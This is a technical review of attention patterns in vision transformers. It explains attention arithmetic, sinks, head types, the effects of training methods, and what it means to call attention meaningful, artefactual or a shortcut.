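# Attention Patterns in Vision Transformers: Telling Meaningful Attention from Artefacts

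## What an attention map of an image shows

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that divides an image into a grid of small squares and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Its central operation, attention, updates the vector for each square using the vectors for all the others. Each contribution has a weight between 0 and 1, and an attention map displays these weights over the image. People tend to read such maps as showing which parts of the image the network uses. Sometimes a map traces the outline of a dog or a bird, but often it also has isolated bright spots in empty sky or a bright corner, which make it hard to tell whether the map is informative about the network or misleading.

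Much of the confusion about attention maps comes from reading too much into the weights. They show where attention falls, but not what information an attended patch contributes or whether the network's output depends on it. The arithmetic that distinguishes these is short enough to go through in full.

### From image to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design that the models in this literature mostly follow. The model divides an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches with sides of P pixels. For example, an image of 224 × 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives a grid of 14 × 14, or 196 patches. Each of these patches is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns that list into a vector of fixed length, called a patch token. The vector keeps this name throughout the network, even as its contents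 change.

A patch's vector doesn't include the patch's position in the image, so the network adds a learned position embedding, one vector for each place in the sequence. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left these out, accuracy on a small ImageNet test fell from 64.2% to 61.4%. The embeddings start with no information about the grid, but after training, neighbouring patches have similar embeddings, and the pattern of similarities reflects the grid's rows and columns.

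A CLS token (for "class") is added to the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens. It belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image. It gathers information from the other tokens as it passes through the network, and its final state serves as the summary of the whole image. A classifier needs only a small extra layer that maps this state to class scores.

A model's name gives its size and the side length of its patches. ViT-B/16 is the "Base" model with 16-pixel patches, and S, L, H and g stand for small, large, huge and giant. Halving the side length quadruples the number of patches, which makes the maps sharper but requires much more computation.

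### Queries, keys and values

Attention starts by multiplying each token by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. To update token i, the network compares i's query with the key of every token j, itself included. It turns the comparisons into weights and uses the weights to mix the values:

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d)

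o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, A_ij is the attention weight that token i gives to token j, and o_i is what token i receives. The first line is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced this scaled form, suggests, without proof, that dividing by √d helps because long vectors otherwise produce large scores, which push the softmax into a region where training barely changes its output.

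The attention weights for one query token always sum to 1. If there are three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the query matches nothing well and the scores are −5, −6 and −7, the weights are the same, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A token that matches the query poorly can therefore still get most of the attention if the others match slightly worse.

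A vision transformer must assign attention weight even when no token has useful information to contribute. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, point out that the network can send this weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero, which keeps the update close to zero too. This is one origin of attention sinks, tokens that draw a disproportionate share of attention from many others. On an attention map, a sink of this kind looks the same as a token that receives heavy attention because its content is useful.

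### Heads, layers and the residual stream

A layer runs several of these computations side by side, each with its own matrices. Each one is a head. ViT-Base has 12 heads per layer and 12 layers; ViT-Large has 16 and 24. The layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, and adds it to the token. After that comes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a two-layer network that works on every token separately, and the layer adds its output as well. Written out, with z for the tokens:

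z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z_next = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size before the next computation. The running sum z is the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to z, and earlier outputs remain in the sum unless a later layer cancels them.

Tokens exchange information only through attention, but this happens in every layer, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image. By the last layer, the token at the position of the dog's ear may hold a good deal of information from elsewhere. A bright square there shows attention to that token, but not necessarily to information about the ear.

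Layer normalisation comes before the queries, keys and values are computed, so a token with a very long vector in the residual stream can still have a very short value vector. The two lengths are easy to confuse.

The CLS row of the last layer shows only what the CLS token collects in that layer, not what it collected in earlier ones. Plotting that row is still reasonable if the model takes its answer from the CLS token alone, because no other row of the last layer can then affect the answer. The other rows update the patch tokens, and no later layer uses those updates.

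### What the training asks of the model

Training, rather than the architecture, determines what the CLS token summarises, so attention maps vary a good deal between models trained in different ways.

In supervised training, the oldest method, the network learns to predict labels that people gave the images. The original ViT used this method, as did DeiT III, a later and widely used training recipe. Image-text matching replaces the label with a caption. CLIP and its open-source counterpart, OpenCLIP, train an image network together with a text network so that an image's vector is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. SigLIP is a variant that classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch.

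Self-distillation uses neither labels nor captions. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced DINO, which trains two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. DINO cuts an image into two large crops and several small ones. The student processes all of them, the teacher processes only the large ones, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output for a different crop of the same image. For example, given a small crop showing part of a dog, the student must match the teacher's output for most of the picture. The teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's. DINO also recentres and sharpens the teacher's output to prevent both copies from giving the same output for every image.

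DINO applies its loss only to the CLS output, but its successor, DINOv2, also gives the patch tokens targets. According to *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026), the training hides some patches from the student, which then has to match the teacher's features at the hidden positions.

Masked reconstruction, best known from the masked autoencoder (MAE), also hides parts of the image, but the network has to fill in the missing pixel values themselves.

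### Which picture is it?

For a 224 × 224 pixel image, ViT-B/16 computes 144 attention matrices, one per head per layer. Each matrix is 197 × 197, which gives about 5.6 million weights in total. Every published map shows either a small selection of these weights or an average over them, and captions do not always make clear which.

In the full matrix, row i shows where token i draws from and column j shows which tokens draw from j. When many tokens attend to the same one, the matrix has a vertical stripe. The stripe stands for a single position, so on the image it would be one bright square. (Stripes across the image itself are a different matter.)

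The familiar heatmap takes the weights that CLS gives to the 196 patches from one row of one attention matrix, arranges them in the 14 × 14 grid and stretches the grid over the photograph. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, credit DINO with making this picture popular. The maps that Caron and colleagues published are CLS rows from the last layer, with the heads shown separately in different colours. They used 480-pixel images and 8-pixel patches, which gives a 60 × 60 grid and a sequence of 3,601 tokens, and part of the maps' sharpness comes from this finer grid. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) also describes the DINO picture as the response to the CLS query in the last attention layer.

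The heatmap leaves out the attention CLS gives to itself, because that weight has no square on the grid. If 0.9 of the weight goes to CLS and 0.1 is spread over the patches, the heatmap can look identical to one from a head that puts all the weight on the patches, because plotting software usually scales the colours to the brightest square. With this scaling, one extreme patch also takes up the whole colour range and the rest of the image goes dark, whatever structure it had.

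Many later papers draw an average over heads instead. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) average the CLS row over all heads of the last layer, and say they follow Darcet and colleagues. Averaging is convenient, but a single head can dominate the average. Suppose one head of twelve puts 0.6 on a corner patch while the other eleven spread their weight evenly over all the tokens. The average for that corner is about 0.055, eleven times what an even spread would give, so the map shows a bright corner even though eleven heads give it no extra weight.

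Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead used attention rollout, which averages the heads in each layer and then multiplies the matrices of all the layers together to account for how information mixes between patches from layer to layer. Rollout is an early step towards attribution maps, which estimate how much each patch contributed to an output. Figures from the ViT and DINO papers therefore show different quantities as well as different models.

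The feature map shows the length (the norm) of each patch token's vector at the end of the network, laid out on the same grid, and contains no attention weights. Darcet and colleagues treated bright spots in attention maps and in feature maps as the same phenomenon. Baxevanakis and colleagues object that this fits the giant DINOv2 model, where the two maps are nearly the same, but not other models. In the large DINOv2 model, they found a patch that dominates the attention map but looks normal in the feature map. A bright spot in a paper's figure may therefore mean that CLS attends to that patch or that the patch's vector is long, and readers have to check the methods section to find out which.

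### A heavy weight on a light vector

In the formula o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, each token's contribution is its weight A_ij multiplied by its value vector v_j. The heatmap shows only the weight.

Suppose a head puts weight 0.7 on one patch, whose value vector has length 0.1, and weight 0.1 on each of three other patches, whose value vectors have length 2. The first patch is seven times as bright on the map as each of the others, but it contributes the least to the head's output. Its contribution has length 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, while each of the others contributes a vector of length 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

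How much the three dim patches contribute together depends on the directions of their values. If the values all point the same way, the contributions add up to a length of 0.6, more than eight times the bright patch's 0.07. If they cancel completely, the head outputs only the bright patch's contribution. Lengths are a better guide than weights, but they don't show how the contributions combine.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made this argument for BERT, a language model, and measured how much it matters. They computed the length of each weighted vector after the head's output matrix, as it enters the residual stream. Earlier work had reported that BERT attends heavily to the separator token, a marker with no meaning of its own. Most of that attention disappeared when measured by the length of the weighted vectors. Across separator tokens,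 the attention weight and the length of the transformed vector before weighting had a rank correlation of −0.69, so tokens with higher weights tended to have shorter vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. The heatmap is therefore most misleading for the tokens that stand out on it, at least in BERT.

The algebra behind that finding also applies to images, but the figures come from text and do not carry over. Darcet and colleagues saw something related in OpenCLIP. They ran LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patch vectors with one another, on the model's keys, queries and values in turn. The keys and queries gave bright spots in the background. The values gave a smooth map, as if the value matrix had filtered out whatever made the tokens at those spots unusual. They judged this by eye and left the explanation for later work, so it is only a hint.

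Even a contribution with a large norm has no effect on the class scores if nothing downstream responds to its direction. After entering the residual stream, it passes through an MLP and any remaining layers before it reaches the part of the model that produces those scores.

### Probes, cosine similarity and ablation

To find out what information a token holds or whether the model depends on it, we need measurements other than attention weights, and three simple ones are common.

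A linear probe tests what information a vector contains. The researcher freezes the network, collects its vectors, and trains a single linear layer to predict something from them, such as the class of the image. Darcet and colleagues, for example, trained probes to predict a patch's position in the grid from its token. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information in an easily readable form, but the probe cannot show whether the network uses it.

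Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths: u · v / (|u| |v|). It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Darcet and colleagues used it to measure how closely a patch resembles its four neighbours, a fair way to spot blank wall or sky. It cannot detect differences in vector length, which are what a feature map displays.

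Ablation tests how much a model's output depends on a particular part, such as a head, a token or a value vector. The researcher removes or replaces that part and measures how the output changes. Fesser and colleagues set the value vectors of heavily attended tokens to zero and measured the effect on the final patch tokens, which a heatmap cannot show. The result also depends on the replacement. A vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers received in training, in which case part of the damage comes from the unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the original vector.

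## The kinds of attention pattern found in trained models

Trained vision transformers contain a fairly small number of recurring attention patterns. Some heads attend to the patch directly to the left, whatever the picture contains. Others attend to a cat's face wherever it appears. Still others produce maps with the same few bright squares in every picture, for no obvious reason.

Comparing maps across different images and different queries (the patches whose attention the maps display) helps to separate these cases. If the bright area keeps the same distance and direction from the query in every image, position determines the pattern. If it moves when the image changes, content affects the pattern, though not necessarily the content a viewer would pick out. If it stays in the same place when either the image or the query changes, neither the query's position nor the image explains it.

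Much of the evidence comes from ViT-Base models of 2020 to 2022. Later studies have confirmed some of it and revised other parts.

### Heads that follow position

Averaging a head's attention maps over thousands of images removes most of what depends on content. Maps for patch tokens also need to be aligned by query position, because a head that always attends one step to the left highlights a different square for each query. Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Matters*, therefore shifted every map before averaging to put the query at the centre. In the resulting "aligned aggregated" map, a head that attends one step left has a bright spot just left of centre.

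They applied this to 5,000 ImageNet images and six ViT-B/16 models that differed in their training. One learned from labels, and the others were CLIP, DINO, MAE, MoCo v3 and BEiT. MoCo is a contrastive method: the network learns to match two altered versions of one image and to tell them apart from other images. BEiT, like MAE, learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. The aligned maps revealed four types of local head:

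- A strict local head attends almost entirely to the query patch itself.
- A soft local head attends to a wider neighbourhood around the query.
- An axial local head attends to a neighbourhood stretched along the row, the column or both.
- An offset local head attends to a point or small region to one side of the query, or above or below it.

Offset heads can represent the arrangement of neighbouring patches, which a symmetrical head can't do on its own. Suppose a patch has a dark neighbour on its left and a light one on its right. A symmetrical head that gives each neighbour a weight of 0.5 outputs 0.5 v_dark + 0.5 v_light. If the neighbours swap places, the output is the same, so it carries no information about which side was dark. A head that attends only to the left neighbour outputs v_dark in the first arrangement and v_light in the second. The MLP can combine this output with the patch's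 own content to detect features such as an edge that runs from dark to light. Convolutional networks have this comparison built in because their filters have a separate weight for each direction.

All six models had offset heads, and Walmer and colleagues concluded that such heads are "absolutely necessary" for vision transformers. Their evidence doesn't show this, since they didn't test a model without offset heads. The argument also strictly holds only while a token is the sum of its content and its position, as it is at the input. Once an MLP has combined the two, a value vector can represent something like "dark, in column five", and a symmetrical head could then pass on the arrangement.

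There is better evidence that directional attention is useful. In *LookHere*, Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues (2024) used masks to restrict eight of the twelve heads in each layer of ViT-B/16 to fixed fields of view, each pointing in a different direction. These masks, with a penalty for distance, replaced the position embeddings. Classification accuracy rose by 1.6% on average, and when they varied the design, they found that the directional masks were crucial.

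Ordinary models can learn a similar division of labour. In a supervised 12-layer ViT, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, found four heads in the second layer that each attend to a different neighbouring patch (right, below, left or above), and four more like them in the third layer.

In the head that attends downwards, patches at the bottom edge of the image have nothing below them and attend to CLS instead. A token receives information from whatever it attends to, so here the information goes from CLS to the bottom row. Li and colleagues interpret the pattern the other way, as information passing row by row to CLS for classification. A simpler explanation is that the attention weights must sum to 1 and CLS serves as a default when the usual target is missing.

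### How far a head attends

Mean attention distance reduces the spatial reach of a head to one number. If p_i is the position of patch i on the grid, then

D = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j A_ij ‖p_i − p_j‖

The sums run over the N patches only, because CLS has no position. For each query, the inner sum gives the attention-weighted average distance to all patches, and the outer sum averages this over queries. Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the measure as a counterpart to the receptive field in a convolutional network, which is the area of the image that can influence a unit.

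A strictly local head has a distance near 0. If the image has sides of length 1, a head that spreads its weight evenly over a fine grid has a distance of about 0.52, and a head in which every patch attends to one corner has a distance of about 0.77. A high value can therefore mean that a head attends to the whole image or that it puts all its weight on a single spot. The measure also ignores direction, so a head that attends one patch to the left and a head that attends equally to all four neighbours both have a distance of about one patch.

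Early work suggested that ViTs mix local and global attention in their lower layers and attend globally in their higher ones. In the lowest layers, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found some heads that already cover most of the image and others with consistently short attention distances. Hybrid models, which run a convolutional network before the transformer, had less of this local attention, so the team suggested that local heads do a similar job to early convolutions. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared the two lowest layers of a ViT with the two highest. They found both local and global heads in the low layers, but only global heads in the high layers.

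Walmer and colleagues found that this account depends on how the model was trained. The last layers were entirely global in the supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo models, but MAE and BEiT kept a mixture of distances to the end. In all six models, the average attention distance started fairly high and fell around layers 3 to 6, so the earliest layers were not the most local. It then rose again in the four models with global last layers.

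The late rise doesn't seem to depend on patch size. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) compared a transformer that treats each pixel as a token with one that treats each block of 2 × 2 pixels as a token. Attention distance increased from the 8th to the 11th layer in both, though the single-pixel model was more local in its early layers.

Attention distance does not show whether the model needs the distant patches. Heads in the last layers can spread their weight across the whole image, but one experiment suggests that late layers need distant patches less than the middle layers do. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) measured how well models recognise shapes from the arrangement of their parts. Restricting each patch's attention to neighbours within one or two steps harmed this ability most in the middle layers,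 and much less in early and late ones. Restricting attention to distant patches had little effect.

### Thirteen patterns between patches

Summarising a head by a single distance discards most of its spatial structure, so Li and colleagues recorded the average attention a patch gives to itself, to the ring of patches one step away, to the ring two steps away, and so on. In low layers, a head's attention was either concentrated on one ring or spread over all of them, while in high layers it was always spread out.

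They also sorted heads by the shape of their patch-to-patch attention matrices. From 1,000 ImageNet images, they kept only the strongest 1% of weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on these simplified matrices, and plotted the compressed versions so that similar matrices lay close together. Looking through the clusters, they identified 13 patterns:

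| What each patch attends to | Number of patterns | Typical depth |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 1 | Lower layers |
| Its left or right neighbour | 2 | Lower layers |
| The patch above or below | 2 | Lower layers |
| Several patches above, below or both | 3 | Middle layers |
| The mirror-image position in the same row | 1 | Not stated |
| Several patches before or after it in the same row | 2 | Lower layers |
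| The same few patches as many other queries | 1 | Higher layers |
| Other patches in the same region, mutually | 1 | Higher layers |

Li and colleagues call the last two patterns content-relevant because the attended patches change from image to image. They call the other patterns mostly content-agnostic. The plot supports this division. A content-agnostic head produces nearly the same matrix for every image, so its 1,000 matrices form a separate, tight cluster, while matrices from the higher layers scatter into one large cloud.

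Attention involving the CLS token follows the same trend. In lower layers, CLS mainly attends to itself or the patches attend to CLS, regardless of the image. In higher layers, CLS attends to particular patches. For one photograph of a macaw, CLS attended to the bird's blue wings in a last-layer head.

The list comes from visual inspection of supervised ViTs, mainly one model, although Li and colleagues describe it as exhaustive. When many patches attend to the same few, the matrix shows a vertical stripe, which they say usually marks patches important to the class, such as a cat's face. An attention sink produces the same stripe, and it would also count as content-relevant by their test if it occupied a different patch of empty background in each image. Telling the two apart requires measurements that the simplified matrices leave out, such as the lengths of the value vectors.

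### Similar tokens and different tokens

Position and content both affect attention through the product of queries and keys, so another way to classify heads is to examine the matrices that produce these vectors. AttentionViz, a visualisation tool from 2023, plots a head's queries and keys as points in one picture. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2024), Pan, Philip and colleagues instead looked for pairs of directions that interact.

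Let x_i and x_j be the vectors of two tokens as they enter a head. Leaving out constant terms, the score before scaling and softmax is

q_i · k_j = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

The scores depend only on the combined matrix W_Qᵀ W_K. A singular value decomposition writes any such matrix as a sum of simple parts, called modes. Each mode has a query direction a_n, a key direction b_n and a strength σ_n, which gives

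q_i · k_j = Σ_n σ_n (a_n · x_i)(b_n · x_j)

A mode raises the score when token i has a component along a_n and token j has one along b_n. For example, if a_n represents wheels and b_n represents car bodies, the mode makes wheel patches attend to car bodies. If both directions represented wheels, it would make wheel patches attend to other wheels.

The cosine similarity of a_n and b_n distinguishes these cases. At 1, tokens attend to tokens that share the feature. At 0, they attend to tokens with a different feature, and at −1 the mode increases attention to tokens with the opposite feature. Pan and colleagues averaged this similarity over each head's modes, giving stronger modes more weight, in 16 models from six families. The average was high in early layers and fell with depth, reaching zero in the middle layers of some models. Pan and colleagues describe the early behaviour as grouping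 and the later behaviour as contextualising, in which a token gathers information about its surroundings.

Similarity in the last layers depended on the training. It rose again in DINO, in DeiT models, in very large ViTs and in SimMIM, which learns to predict the pixels of hidden patches. Pan and colleagues found that this rise disappeared when a SimMIM model was fine-tuned for classification. They suggest that filling in hidden patches rewards agreement between similar tokens, while classification rewards collecting different aspects of a scene.

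They also tested attention on 2,001 images, each containing a group of similar objects and one odd one. In most models, a patch on an object attended mainly to the same kind of object in early layers, and increasingly to the other kind or the background in later layers. This is weaker evidence than the modes, because background covers much of most pictures. Its share of attention will therefore grow as heads become more global, even if the heads have no preference for dissimilar tokens.

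The modes leave another question open, because two tokens can be similar in position rather than content. Early grouping might partly be the work of local heads that match nearby position embeddings. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates the two by splitting every patch vector into three parts:

- the average over all images and positions
- the average for that position over all images, minus the overall average
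- whatever remains, which the paper calls content

It then measures how much each combination of parts contributes to each mode. In a supervised ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 model with registers, content-content interactions contribute the most, followed by content-position interactions. Whole heads also specialise in content, position, or a combination of the two. This confirms the older finding that some heads work by position, but adds a mixed class missing from a division into content-agnostic and content-relevant heads. The paper also confirms that query and key directions are well aligned in early layers and nearly perpendicular in deep ones.

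These contributions are to the scores before the softmax, so they are not shares of attention weight. "Content" here includes everything about a token that varies between images. Even an unusual vector at an empty patch of sky counts as content if it appears at a different place in each image.

### How training changes the maps

The largest differences between training methods appear in the middle and late layers. Walmer and colleagues averaged each head's CLS maps over their 5,000 images, this time without shifting them.

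In DINO and MoCo, late-layer attention maps averaged over many images show a blob in the centre, because individual maps tend to follow the main object, which photographers tend to put in the middle. MAE and BEiT have more varied maps, which Walmer and colleagues attribute to the need to reconstruct every part of the image.

The supervised model and CLIP have what Walmer and colleagues call Sparse Repeating Patterns, which are scattered bright squares with no apparent spatial meaning. They recur across heads and layers and appear for patch queries as well as CLS. The squares are still visible when attention is averaged over 5,000 images, so they must stay in much the same places from image to image, as fixed-position sinks would. Even so, the features in these layers continue to improve. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the network has finished analysing the scene's layout by then and is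 working towards its final decision, but they didn't test this.

Later results from other image-text models only partly agree. *HERO* (2025) compared CLS maps between the layers of two CLIP models. In the Base model, the maps of layers 1 to 6 resemble one another, as do those of layers 7 to 12. The Large model also splits at its halfway point. This fits the repetition across late layers, although maps that are similar within one image need not recur in others.

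*Speed-up of Vision Transformer Models by Attention-aware Token Filtering* (2025) found that in the first of SigLIP's 27 layers, certain regions receive high attention in every image, while in the last layer, the regions that receive high attention vary with the image. Training with captions therefore doesn't always lead to sparse repeating patterns in late layers.

A map can also be the same for every query within one image but change from image to image. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in contrastive models. In the late layers of MoCo v3, patches in different parts of an image had almost identical attention maps, which followed the outline of the object. In SimMIM, however, each patch attended mainly to its surroundings and to similar patches.

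They measured the effect with normalised mutual information:

NMI = I(q, k) / √(H(q) H(k))

The query position q is chosen at random, and k is a position drawn according to that query's attention weights. I(q, k) measures how much information q gives about k, and H measures how spread out each distribution is. NMI is 1 if every patch attends only to itself and 0 if all patches have the same attention map, whether that map shows a dog's outline or two corner patches. In the later layers, NMI was much lower for MoCo than for SimMIM. Park and colleagues report consistent behaviour in DINO, which they count as contrastive, and in MAE and BEiT, which use masked image modelling as SimMIM does.

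When all patches attend to the same places, the attention layer adds nearly the same vector to each. This moves the patches of one image together and different images apart. Park and colleagues argue that this helps a model classify whole images but makes it worse at tasks that need a separate answer for each patch, such as detecting objects.

*Learning with Unmasked Tokens Drives Stronger Vision Learners* (2023) also shows DINO maps in which a background patch attends to the foreground object. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derives mathematically, for a model of the data, that masked reconstruction leads to diverse attention patterns and contrastive learning leads to global ones. A bright object in a DINO map is therefore not evidence that the chosen query is specially related to that object.

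It is less clear that the finding applies to DINOv2, which also trains patch tokens directly. The 2026 decomposition did not measure NMI, but it found that DINOv2 spreads its interactions over more modes than the supervised ViT and gives more weight to combinations of content and position. The position parts of DINOv2's tokens also keep the layout of the two-dimensional grid through every layer, while those of the supervised model collapse almost to a line by layer 5. DINOv2 could still produce similar maps for different queries, but these results are a reason not to assume by default that newer models share the homogeneity of MoCo and the first DINO.

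### Foreground heads and background heads

Which patches may attend to each other also affects what heads learn. Full attention takes a lot of computation for large images, so some models divide the image into separate windows and allow attention only within each window. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, trained two 32-layer vision transformers from scratch, each connected to a small language model. One used full attention in every layer, while the other used windows in 28 layers and full attention in the remaining four.

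They plotted the total attention each patch receives from all the others, rather than CLS maps. With full attention, some heads gave more attention to foreground objects and others to the background, and each head's pattern was consistent across all the images they analysed. With windowed attention, the heads' maps looked much more alike and had grid-like artefacts along the window borders.

For each head and image, He and colleagues calculated the AUROC, which is how often a random foreground patch receives more attention than a random background patch. They scored each head as max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC), so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, whether the head favours foreground or background. The average score over images, layers and heads was 0.606 for full attention and 0.577 for windowed attention, both much closer to no separation than to perfect separation. Both models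 used a single random seed.

Some of the gap arises because each patch distributes a total weight of 1 within its window. A window of 64 patches therefore always receives a total of 64, whether it shows a dog or grass, and a head can favour the foreground only in windows that contain both foreground and background. With overlapping windows the score was 0.588, and it reached 0.600 when He and colleagues also reordered the patches so that neighbours in the sequence were mostly neighbours in the image. The closed window borders seem to matter more than the limited range of attention.

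The same ranking appeared in existing models. Eleven encoders with full attention scored from 0.610 to 0.648, and five with windowed attention scored from 0.584 to 0.586. The five windowed encoders are similar in design, however, because four share the vision transformer design of Qwen2.5-VL and the fifth has the same size and number of layers.

The score also can't show that a head's role is stable. It takes the larger value separately for each image, so a head that favoured the foreground in one image and the background in the next would still score well. The evidence for stable roles comes from comparing individual heads across images. Even in that comparison, a head that always favoured the centre would look like a foreground head whenever the main object was in the middle.

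## What "meaningful" and "spurious" mean when said of attention

The AUROC score that He and colleagues used measures how well a head separates objects from background, not how much the network relies on that head. A head that traces a dog therefore scores higher than one that always attends one patch to the left, even if the network relies only on the second. Whether attention is "meaningful" thus depends on the standard, and researchers use at least four, often without saying which.

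### Four standards for meaningful attention

- Location: the attention falls on the object, as judged by eye or against a hand-drawn mask.
- Local content: the attended token still carries information about its own patch.
- Function: the head does work that someone can identify, such as passing on what lies to the left.
- Dependence: removing or altering what the head attended to changes the model's output.

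Each standard needs its own measurement. An object mask is enough to test location, and a linear probe can test local content. Researchers have to study what the head passes on across many images to establish function, and intervene in the network or the image to establish dependence.

Attention can meet any one of these standards without meeting the others. If a head's attention covers a dog, but the tokens there no longer describe their own patches and the head's output is close to zero, the attention meets only the location standard. If the same head attends to grass instead, and the token there still describes grass, the attention meets only the local content standard.

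The no-op sinks that Fesser and colleagues studied come close to showing function on its own. Setting a sink's value vector to zero barely changed the final patch tokens, but removing the attention to it disrupted them, presumably because the weight then went to tokens with ordinary values. The head's function is to add nothing, and the content of the sink token hardly matters. Dependence can also occur on its own. Removing a head may lower accuracy even though its map misses the object, its tokens have lost their local content and nobody can say what it computes.

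### Three senses of spurious

In statistics, a spurious relationship arises from coincidence or confounding rather than causation. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found that machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely and judge a correlation by its practical effects, such as whether it hurts performance. Applied to attention, "spurious" can mean three separate faults.

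An artefact is a bright patch that doesn't represent the image content at its location. Baxevanakis and colleagues instead define artefacts by appearance, as anomalous patterns in a map. Their definition is easier to apply, but it can include meaningful patches. For example, a red ball on an empty lawn might produce one isolated bright patch that does represent the ball.

A shortcut is a real dependence on the wrong part of the scene. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this problem. It is also called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans relied on the questioner's facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing the face. Which part is wrong depends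 on the task. For example, water is decent evidence for a boat in holiday photographs but doesn't help identify one in a dry dock.

A misleading map gives the viewer a false impression of what the output depends on. The fault is in the map or in how people read it, and the model may be fine. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether three types of explanation, including attribution maps, could reveal that a model relied on signals planted in its training data. The models tested verifiably did so, but the explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know what signal to look for, especially for signals such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also pointed to planted signals that a model didn't rely on.

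*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) complicates this result. A classifier trained on heatmaps could tell with very high certainty whether a model relied on a planted signal. It could do so even when the images came from unaffected classes and did not contain the signal, so that a person would see nothing unusual in the heatmaps. A heatmap can therefore contain information about whether a model relies on a signal and still mislead a viewer.

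### Four hard cases

| Case | Location | Local content | Function | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A local head ignores objects but passes on edge information | Fails | Passes | Passes | Needs a test |
| A blank-sky patch stores a summary of the image | Fails | Fails | Passes if other tokens read the summary | Needs a test |
| A head outlines the dog, but removing it changes nothing | Passes | Needs a test | Needs a test | Fails |
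| A classifier recognises a boat by the water | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The local head attends to the same neighbouring patch whether that patch shows a dog or a wall, so its map never looks like an object. The head is not spurious in any of the three senses unless someone presents its map as an outline of what matters in the image.

The closest evidence on dependence concerns heads that follow the continuity of contours. In an experiment in *I Walk the Line* (2026), replacing the outputs of the five most continuity-sensitive heads in earlier layers with their averages lowered the accuracy of a probe for object binding, the grouping of patches that belong to one object. The researchers compared the drop with the effect on scrambled images and call the results positive but somewhat preliminary. The probe also measures what a later layer contains rather than the model's final output.

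The blank-sky patch is an artefact. Darcet and colleagues found that a classifier could identify an image's class much more accurately from one high-norm token than from an ordinary patch token. They suggest that large models discard local information at redundant patches to make room for global information. But the summary stored in the sky patch may consist mainly of information about the dog, so it is not a shortcut.

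The dependence standard is also ambiguous in this case, because the output might depend on the token but not on the pixels beneath it. Repainting the sky a different blue might leave the output unchanged, because the token's content came from elsewhere in the image. But deleting the token in a late layer might remove something the output needs.

The dog-outlining head may contribute little to the output, because its value vectors may be negligible or later layers may ignore what it adds. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review experiments, mostly on language models, in which researchers could remove some prominent heads with almost no effect. They point out that if two components do the same job, removing either one changes little, while removing both changes a lot. So if removing the dog-outlining head alone has little effect, its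 function remains open until someone also removes its likely substitutes. That result also wouldn't show that the dog is irrelevant to the output, because other heads may carry the same information.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the boat case. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, which predates transformers and summarises the statistics of small image regions. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the output score among the pixels, showed that the "boat" score depended mainly on water at the bottom of the picture. The model classified a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane". In a neural network trained on the same categories, the wreck's outline still counted as evidence for "boat".

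A transformer that worked like the Fisher vector model would meet every standard except location. Its attention to water would be a shortcut, and a map that highlighted the water would accurately show this flaw in the model. Altering the map to outline the boat instead would make it misleading.

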